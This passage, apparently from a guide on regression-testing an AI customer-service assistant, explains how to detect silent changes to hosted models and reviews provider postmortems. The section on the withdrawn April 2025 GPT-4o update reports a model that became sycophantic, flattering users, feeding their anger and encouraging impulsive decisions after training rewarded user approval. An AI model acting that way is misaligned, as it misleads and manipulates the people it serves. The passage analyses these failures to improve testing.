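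| Third (3.2.0 to 3.2.1) | Descriptions, or fixes to the reference solution | Keep | A clearer title for a case |

When the first number changes, the team needs an overlap, in which it runs the same systems on both the old and new versions. Suppose the shop removes ten of its 200 cases, repairs 15 and adds 40. In October, assistant A passed 192 of the 200 old cases (96.0%). In November, assistant B passes 214 of the 230 new ones (93.0%). B looks worse, but the engineers still have A, so they run it on the 55 repaired and added cases:

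| Cases | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 175 unchanged | 169 | 170 |
| 15 repaired | 14 | 14 |
| 40 added | 29 | 30 |
| All 230 in the new suite | 212 (92.2%) | 214 (93.0%) |

The new cases are harder, and B does at least as well as A in every row. If A's October results are more than a few weeks old, the engineers should run A again on the unchanged cases too, in case the model or the test environment has changed since.

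In Maiorano's study, task success declined significantly as the suite grew. He plausibly attributes this to harder cases, but success would also have declined if the assistant had got worse. Separate scores for the original 59 cases, which the study lacks, would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

It is tempting to convert old scores with a formula instead. For the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran on both versions of Terminal-Bench, the best-fitting line was

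new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would then be expected to score 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than seven points above its predicted score. The two weakest agents scored lower than before, because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that they rarely solved. The formula describes the average agent, so it can't replace rerunning the system a team cares about.

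### Whether the upkeep is worth it

If the shop's cases needed repair at the same rate as Terminal-Bench's, about 63 of the 200 would need it within months. They should last longer, because the refund database is self-contained and most of the Terminal-Bench failures came from ambitious tasks with unclear instructions or outside dependencies. If 40 cases a year needed an hour's work each, the shop would spend one working week a year on repairs. A release that lowered the success rate by five percentage points would cause 500 extra failures in a month of 10,000 conversations. Preventing one such release would justify the suite for the shop. An internal tool with a dozen patient users might not justify more than the first 20 cases.

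The more serious problem is false confidence. Anthropic warns that automated tests can mislead when they don't match real use, and its own harmful prompt change passed several weeks of internal testing. A score of 98% means only that the assistant handles nearly all the situations somebody thought to include. It can also discourage engineers from reading transcripts, where they would notice situations the tests miss.

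The shop can test the suite itself by damaging the assistant on purpose. Bhardwaj adapts this idea from mutation testing, which means planting small faults in code to see whether its tests catch them. Xiong and colleagues used mutation testing to check the tests of agent code. The engineers could delete the gift-card rule from the prompt, or make the order lookup return the wrong customer, and run the suite on the damaged version. If the score stays at 98%, they should read the transcripts. Either the model follows the rule without being told, or the assistant is now making mistakes that the suite misses.

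## Detecting unannounced changes in models served by others

The shop's release gate runs the suite only when one of its own engineers changes something, so a change to the model by the provider doesn't trigger it. Running the suite every day would cost about $11,000 a year, assuming 200 cases, five trials per case and the three cents per trial that Bhardwaj paid. A cheaper approach is to check often whether the model has changed and run the full suite only when it has.

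### What can change behind a fixed name

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", which has been available since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Such changes can have large effects. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through an alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

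A pinned version protects the shop from this kind of replacement, but the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are only part of what the shop rents. A provider might compress the weights to save memory (quantization), or move the model to new serving software or hardware, which changes how its calculations are rounded. It might also route some requests to a smaller model at busy times, tighten a safety filter or add hidden instructions. Three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok answered users of the social network X under an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

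Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. Changes to these occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the behaviour of a pinned Claude model drifted during the study. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials, but in the closest configuration the researchers could later recover, it did so in every trial. One component of the bias they were measuring halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the drift.

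Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. GPT-4.1 favoured graduates of elite universities in September 2025. A year later, under the same dated identifier, the preference had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Two measurements a year apart can't show when the change happened or what caused it.

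### What providers promise

Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned identifiers, but only five document identifiers that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of the versions their aliases currently point to. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety reports. The study covers only what companies disclose, so it doesn't show how often they change the models they serve.

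Providers eventually retire every pinned version. OpenAI's policies, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the *Model Support Policy* of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, set out how much notice customers get.

| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
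| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | – |

Providers don't always keep to these periods. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although both look like generally available models. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but its list gives no such reason. Facchini found that providers had missed their stated notice periods in both cases that could be checked.

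Retirement is hard to overlook, because requests to a retired Claude model fail. OpenAI lets programs look up a model's shutdown date, so the shop's harness could check it every night. Hosted testing tools can be shut down too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its own evaluation service and directed customers to another product, Promptfoo.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the first half of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money. OpenAI denied this. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions. In the first version of the paper, the share of prime numbers that GPT-4 recognised as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Tom's Hardware reported this drop in *Researchers Chart Alarming Decline in ChatGPT Response Quality*. The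 share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton researchers, replied the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capability, which it acquires in its long initial training, from its behaviour, which later and cheaper fine-tuning can change. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They then tried 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30, which rules out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They took this to mean that both versions were guessing, with different default answers.

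Their objection to the code test was similar. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs. These marks help a person reading a chat window but stop the text from running as code, so the test counted those programs as failures.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October. They added 500 composite numbers and also tested the programs after removing the extra text.

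| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs, exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs, with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |

The code result supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the June programs were more often correct. The new prime-number result seems to support Chen and colleagues, but a program that called a number composite if it was even or ended in 5, and prime otherwise, would also have scored about 84%, as March GPT-4 did. This is because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. March GPT-4 got 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right, which is close to how that program would have done.

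Guessing is a less likely explanation for the results on a third task, counting the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it was right 27.0% and 32.0% of the time. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version not following the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 2,163 characters to 10. This looks like a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability, although neither side showed that a different prompt would restore the March performance.

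Chen and colleagues showed that two versions of a model released three months apart could respond very differently to the same prompt. When asked to answer "yes or no" in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because it had begun to write "Yes" with a capital letter. To check one comparison against chance, they also ran the same version twice. On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions, compared with 2.8% or 7.0% between runs of the same version.

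Narayanan and Kapoor showed that these tests gave no good evidence of lost ability, but agreed that a change in behavior can break a product just as badly. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that such drift happens and needs continuous monitoring. The programmer Simon Willison recalled on his blog (2023) that he had doubted GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

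The dispute concerned two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so anyone could test both. A change to the model served under a pinned version name is harder to study because the old behaviour is no longer available for comparison. Someone must have measured that behaviour before the change and must keep measuring afterwards.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to do this. Some endpoints return not only the chosen token but also the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so 100% becomes 0 and 50% becomes −0.69. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests because of server load and rounding, so a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. The method compares averages instead:

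1. Send the single letter "x", and request one token of output with the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens.
2. Repeat this *N* times at an earlier date and *N* times at a later one. If a token is missing from a response, assign it the lowest value in that response.
3. Average each token's log-probability at each date.
4. Calculate *S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens.
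5. Pool all 2*N* responses, divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate *S*. Do this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random divisions that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.50 in March and −0.55, −1.30 and −2.35 in June. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.20. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give 0.20 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003, and the endpoint has almost certainly changed. Step 5 is a permutation test, which works because the dates would be interchangeable if nothing had changed.

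Fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, which slightly shifts its response to almost any input. This is why one letter can reveal a change in how the model handles refunds.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little more, deleting weights or adding random noise. The method reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights. A test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions detected a deletion reliably only when about 6% of the weights were gone, and one that compared longer text answers to 25 prompts only when half were. Across all the alterations, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the algebra questions and 67% for the text comparison. The difference between the method and the algebra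 questions is small enough to be chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with the log-probability method, $146 with the text comparison and $332 with the algebra questions. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers hourly over more than four months, though many for only part of that time. Applying the permutation test every hour at the usual 5% threshold would have produced more than 400 false alarms per endpoint per year. So they instead compared each 24-hour window with the one before and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

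Even this strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. None were on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. A strict rule misses small changes, so the other endpoints may have changed too.

### Methods that need only text

Many endpoints return no log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them, using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the output. At temperature 0, most prompts always produce the same first token, even after a slight change to the model. With a border input, tiny variations in rounding determine which of the two tokens the model outputs, so the result varies between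 requests. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token every time.

To find border inputs, the method sends many random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one output. It samples each of five border inputs 50 times for reference, then three times in each later check. If all five are even ties between two tokens and the model hasn't changed, a single prompt will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five will do so in only about one in 1,000 checks, so that result is strong evidence that the model has changed.

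This method was nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking in controlled tests, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which said it had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

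The main weakness of border inputs is that they depend on very low temperatures, which the newest Claude models don't offer. After a change, the old border inputs may also no longer produce ties, so the shop would have to search for new ones.

Stability Monitor avoids both problems but needs many more requests. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it sends the same set of prompts to every endpoint and collects 800 short responses, which together form a "fingerprint". It converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares two fingerprints with a measure called energy distance:

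*E* = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new response) − (average distance between two old responses) − (average distance between two new responses)

If the endpoint hasn't changed, old and new responses are as far apart as two responses from the same date, and *E* is close to zero. The system sums *E* over the prompts, runs a permutation test and accumulates the evidence over successive fingerprints, using statistics that account for repeated testing. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and starts again from a new baseline.

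Leshin and colleagues, most of whom work at Project VAIL, which runs the system, tested it on a model they served themselves. They took hourly fingerprints and made five changes separately. The first fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and compressed weights. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. So small a change barely affects the output. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, it would raise the likelier token's probability from 81% to 84%. Log-probability tracking might miss such a change, since it uses the probabilities before temperature is applied.

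In November 2025, the system compared the live endpoints of several companies that served the same open model, Kimi K2. The endpoint of the model's developer, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm, while nearly every fingerprint from another host, DeepInfra, did. In December the system flagged a change at a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers.

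| Method | What it requires | Requests per check | Confirmed on live endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 | None of 37 suspected changes |
| Border inputs | Very low temperature | 15 | 1 of 8, by a public changelog |
| Stability Monitor | Ordinary text output | 800 | 1, by the provider |

If the shop buys access through a reseller, it may also want to check that it's getting the model it pays for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option with results from an endpoint they trust. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. The method detected most substitutions among 16 models, but it sometimes also flagged the right model when the reseller served it with different settings.

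### What an alarm leaves open

Few of the suspected changes have an independent explanation. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, it's hard to know how many alarms were false.

The method is also limited to endpoints that return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, and only 164 returned them. A provider can unintentionally make the method more expensive. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require an output limit of at least 16 tokens, although the method uses only one.

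An alarm also doesn't mean the model got worse. These methods can detect changes much too small to affect a refund, and some changes are improvements. At one host, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The June version of GPT-4 would have set off any of these alarms, yet it wrote more correct programs than the March version.

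The opposite error, missing a change that affects the assistant, is more dangerous. A provider that routes requests by difficulty might send "x" to one model and a long refund conversation to another, and the probe would not detect changes to the second model. A new safety filter might react only to messages about payment cards. A change that made the assistant end its replies too early could leave the first token the same. A monitor that detects no change therefore can't replace testing the assistant on refunds.

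### From an alarm to the regression suite

The shop can use these probes to decide when to run its suite, which can then show whether refunds are affected. Chauvin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which cheap monitoring leads to a more thorough investigation. For the shop, it could work like this:

1. Repeat the probe for a day to rule out a brief fault. Meanwhile, check the provider's changelog and the shop's own logs, since an engineer may have updated a library or changed a setting.
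2. Pause any prompt experiment in progress. If the old prompt ran before the alarm and the new one after it, run both again.
3. Run all 200 cases five times with the usual graders, and compare the results case by case with the latest stored baseline.
4. Read the transcripts of cases that broke, and check reply length, tool calls and output format even if the score held up. In 2023, a capital letter would have been enough to break a program that expected "[yes]".
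5. If the drop is within the accepted margin, record the date and save the new results as the baseline. If it's larger, change the prompt, move to another pinned version or find another host for the same model.

The comparison in step 3 is weaker than one between two prompts, because the engineers can't run the old model again or alternate its trials with the new model's. They depend entirely on the baseline, so the baseline should be recent and include several trials per case. Given the noise estimated earlier, five trials per case would usually reveal a drop of about four points. If a smaller drop remains uncertain, the engineers could watch live conversations more closely.

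A run of 1,000 trials would cost about $30. Monthly runs to refresh the baseline would cost $360 a year and would also catch some changes that the probes miss. If alarms came about once a year, as they did on average for the 189 endpoints, the extra runs they triggered would add very little to the cost. The plan would fail on an endpoint like DeepInfra's, where an alarm sounded almost every time. The shop would do better there to ignore the alarms and test on a fixed schedule, or to choose a more stable host.

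## Quality losses that passed the tests

A provider can test its own change much more directly than a customer can, because it knows when the change happens and can run the old version beside the new one. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have released changes that passed their tests and made their products worse. Both companies have publicly explained some of these failures, and their accounts of three show which tests were run and why those tests missed the fault.

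### Anthropic's server bugs, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. When the complaints became more frequent in late August, it investigated and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

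The first bug began on 5 August, when a routing error started sending about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore got many bad answers while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other.

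About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a constant error rate of 0.8% could affect that many people, because a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of hitting the fault if each message were routed independently. The error was less common on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

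The second bug was a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a user who asked for code might see an obvious syntax error in it.

The third bug was an error in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for its TPU chips, and a workaround for an earlier problem had been hiding it. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added the workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 after rewriting the code and, they believed, fixing the cause. Without it, the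 compiler error sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and had released them to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these tests missed the quality losses. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result may not show it. The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too heavily. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected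 them with that day's routine load change.

The company reversed the faulty TPU setting on 2 September and deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Also on 4 September, it removed the code that triggered the compiler fault from Haiku 3.5. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

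### What a 0.8% fault does to a test score

If the shop had run its 200 refund cases through the faulty routing in early August, with one request per case, an average of 200 × 0.008 = 1.6 requests would have reached the wrong servers. About one run in five would have had no misrouted requests (0.992²⁰⁰ = 20%). Even if every misrouted request had failed, the score would have fallen by at most about 0.8 points on average, while the smallest drop the shop can reliably detect with one trial per case is about 5.9 points.

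More trials would help, but the shop would need a lot of them. A fault that strikes at random lowers every case's chance of passing by about the same proportion, so prediction noise is the main obstacle. With the shop's earlier estimate of 0.06 for the prediction variance in a comparison, an 80% chance of detecting the drop requires

2.8² × 0.06 / 0.008² ≈ 7,350 trials

before the fault and as many again after it, or about 37 runs of the whole suite each time. If the model recovered from half of the bad requests, the drop would be 0.4 points and the number of trials would rise to about 29,400.

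Real refund conversations take several requests, which could make the fault easier to detect. If each request were routed independently, a ten-request conversation would have a 7.7% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Sticky routing reduces this advantage because, if every conversation stayed on the server where it started, only about 0.8% of conversations would be affected, though those might go badly throughout.

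These figures assume that the test requests go through the live routing. A suite that sent its requests straight to a correctly configured server would have found nothing wrong, even in the hour when 16% of users' requests were misrouted. Anthropic doesn't explain how its evaluations reached the models, but it promised to run them continuously on "true production systems" and gives the routing error as an example of what this should catch.

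Looking for a specific symptom takes far fewer requests than watching an average. A working assistant almost never puts Thai characters in an English reply about a refund, so one such reply is enough to justify an investigation. If the corruption appeared in 0.8% of replies (Anthropic gives no figure), about 375 replies would give the shop a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, but this kind of test only catches symptoms that somebody has thought of in advance.

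### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code users began reporting worse results in early March 2026. Anthropic eventually traced the reports to three changes in the product around the model. The API was unaffected, so a customer monitoring the model's endpoint would have seen nothing unusual.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's own evaluations showed "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good trade and explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on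 7 April the company restored high effort.

The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, which gives it a record of why it made each edit. To make resuming a session cheaper and faster, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting older reasoning at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the servers reprocess more text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

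The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

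Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case". Willison had 11 of them open when he read the company's explanation, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. The shop's suite probably misses idle sessions too. Its simulated customers reply at once, so no case covers a customer who asks for a refund, leaves and comes back later.

The last change was the instruction to write less, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no regression. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after the ablation with a broader set of evaluations showed the 3% drop.

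The 3% drop could be due to chance, since Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing two sentences from a prompt is a small change, so the company didn't need strong evidence to make it.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing the code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained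 in reply that one suspected setting only hid the reasoning from the screen and didn't reduce it.

Anthropic's evaluations showed a small loss with the lower effort setting, which the company accepted. InfoQ's statement that the evaluations and internal use caught none of the three problems is therefore not quite accurate.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. Changes that might make the model less capable will get broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release. The company also used newer tools to repeat its code review of the faulty caching change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code to read, but Opus 4.6 did not.

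### The withdrawn GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI first blamed its focus on short-term user feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. That post didn't mention any warning before the release. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the tests and the decision to go ahead.

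The update combined several changes to how OpenAI trained the model. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

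Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behaviour:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

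No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't turned them into release tests. Some testers felt uneasy about the update, but its scores were good, and OpenAI chose to release it.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People tend to like flattery, so adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The test also relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the company had just added to training. If training teaches a model to earn approval in undesirable ways, the model will score higher on a test that counts approval.

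Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In their account, the update, known inside the company as HH, was one of a handful of finalists. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts include doubts raised before the release, but they differ on how specific those doubts were.

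Users complained immediately. OpenAI watched the feedback for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving acceptably. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores are good, and to try some updates with volunteers first.

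The version OpenAI restored, an update from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version as the default because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A regression test can easily miss this kind of problem because it compares a new version with an old one, and shows no change if both have the same fault.

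Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, thinks the company should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but wonders what they would have shown (*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so it was possible to write one. But OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much, and weigh the result against an A/B test in which users seemed to prefer the new model.

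### Why the tests missed the faults

The three incidents involved seven harmful changes. The last column lists a test that might have caught each one, though such tests are much easier to think of in hindsight.

| Change | Days until the company began to fix or reverse it | Why it reached users | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 30 | Too rare to move a noisy score, and perhaps outside the tested path | Continuous tests through the live routing |
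| Corrupted tokens | 8 | No test looked for stray characters | A search of replies for unexpected characters |
| Compiler fault | 9 or 10 for Haiku 3.5 | The fault depended on batch size and configuration | Tests with the batch sizes of live traffic |
| Lower default effort | 34 | Anthropic saw a small loss and accepted it | A trial with some users before changing the default for all |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 | No effective test of resumed sessions, and staff ran different versions | Resuming an idle session in the public version |
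| Length limit | 4 | The set of evaluations was too narrow | The broader set that Anthropic ran later |
| GPT-4o update | 4 | No test for sycophancy, and good scores outweighed the testers' doubts | A sycophancy evaluation able to block a release |

More trials of the same cases would have helped mainly with the misrouted requests. For most of the other faults, the company needed a different test or more realistic conditions. For example, rerunning the shop's refund suite would not show what happens when a customer comes back after an hour.

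Combinations of changes caused problems in all three incidents. An old workaround hid the compiler fault until engineers removed the workaround. The length limit reduced quality when combined with other edits to the prompt, and the GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked good alone. Testing changes one at a time makes a fault easier to trace, but a team also has to test the exact combination it will release.

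The lower effort setting and the GPT-4o update reached users because people misjudged them. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. The outcome supports him, but one case can't show how much weight testers' doubts deserve in general. Testers may have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out well, and OpenAI hasn't published any figures on this. A team could find out by asking its testers to record a verdict before every release and later comparing those verdicts with what users experienced.

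Anthropic's decision on effort is harder to criticise, given the evidence it had. Its evaluations measured both the loss in quality and the gain in speed. They couldn't measure whether users would care more about quality or speed, and the company learned that only from the complaints.

### Complaints when nothing has changed

Users noticed all three problems before the companies understood them, but a rise in complaints does not always mean a regression, because people can also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. They can choose one answer, call it a tie, or vote that both are bad. The researchers used only votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models with fixed versions.

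When people compared the same two models again, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. People often compared 14 of the pairs in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, people who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start, so they could still tell which answer was better even though they had become less willing to accept either.

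Regular visitors also became stricter, so new visitors with higher standards could explain only part of this. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. The trend remained after the researchers allowed for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and it was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. However, they didn't have the text of the prompts, so they couldn't compare votes on identical questions.

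Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in rejections, so a provider that looked only at its own model could easily have concluded that the model had got worse. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu subtracted the trend measured on the other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The shop could make a similar comparison by having customers or staff rate a few saved replies from March alongside new ones. If the ratings of both fell equally, people's standards would probably have risen.

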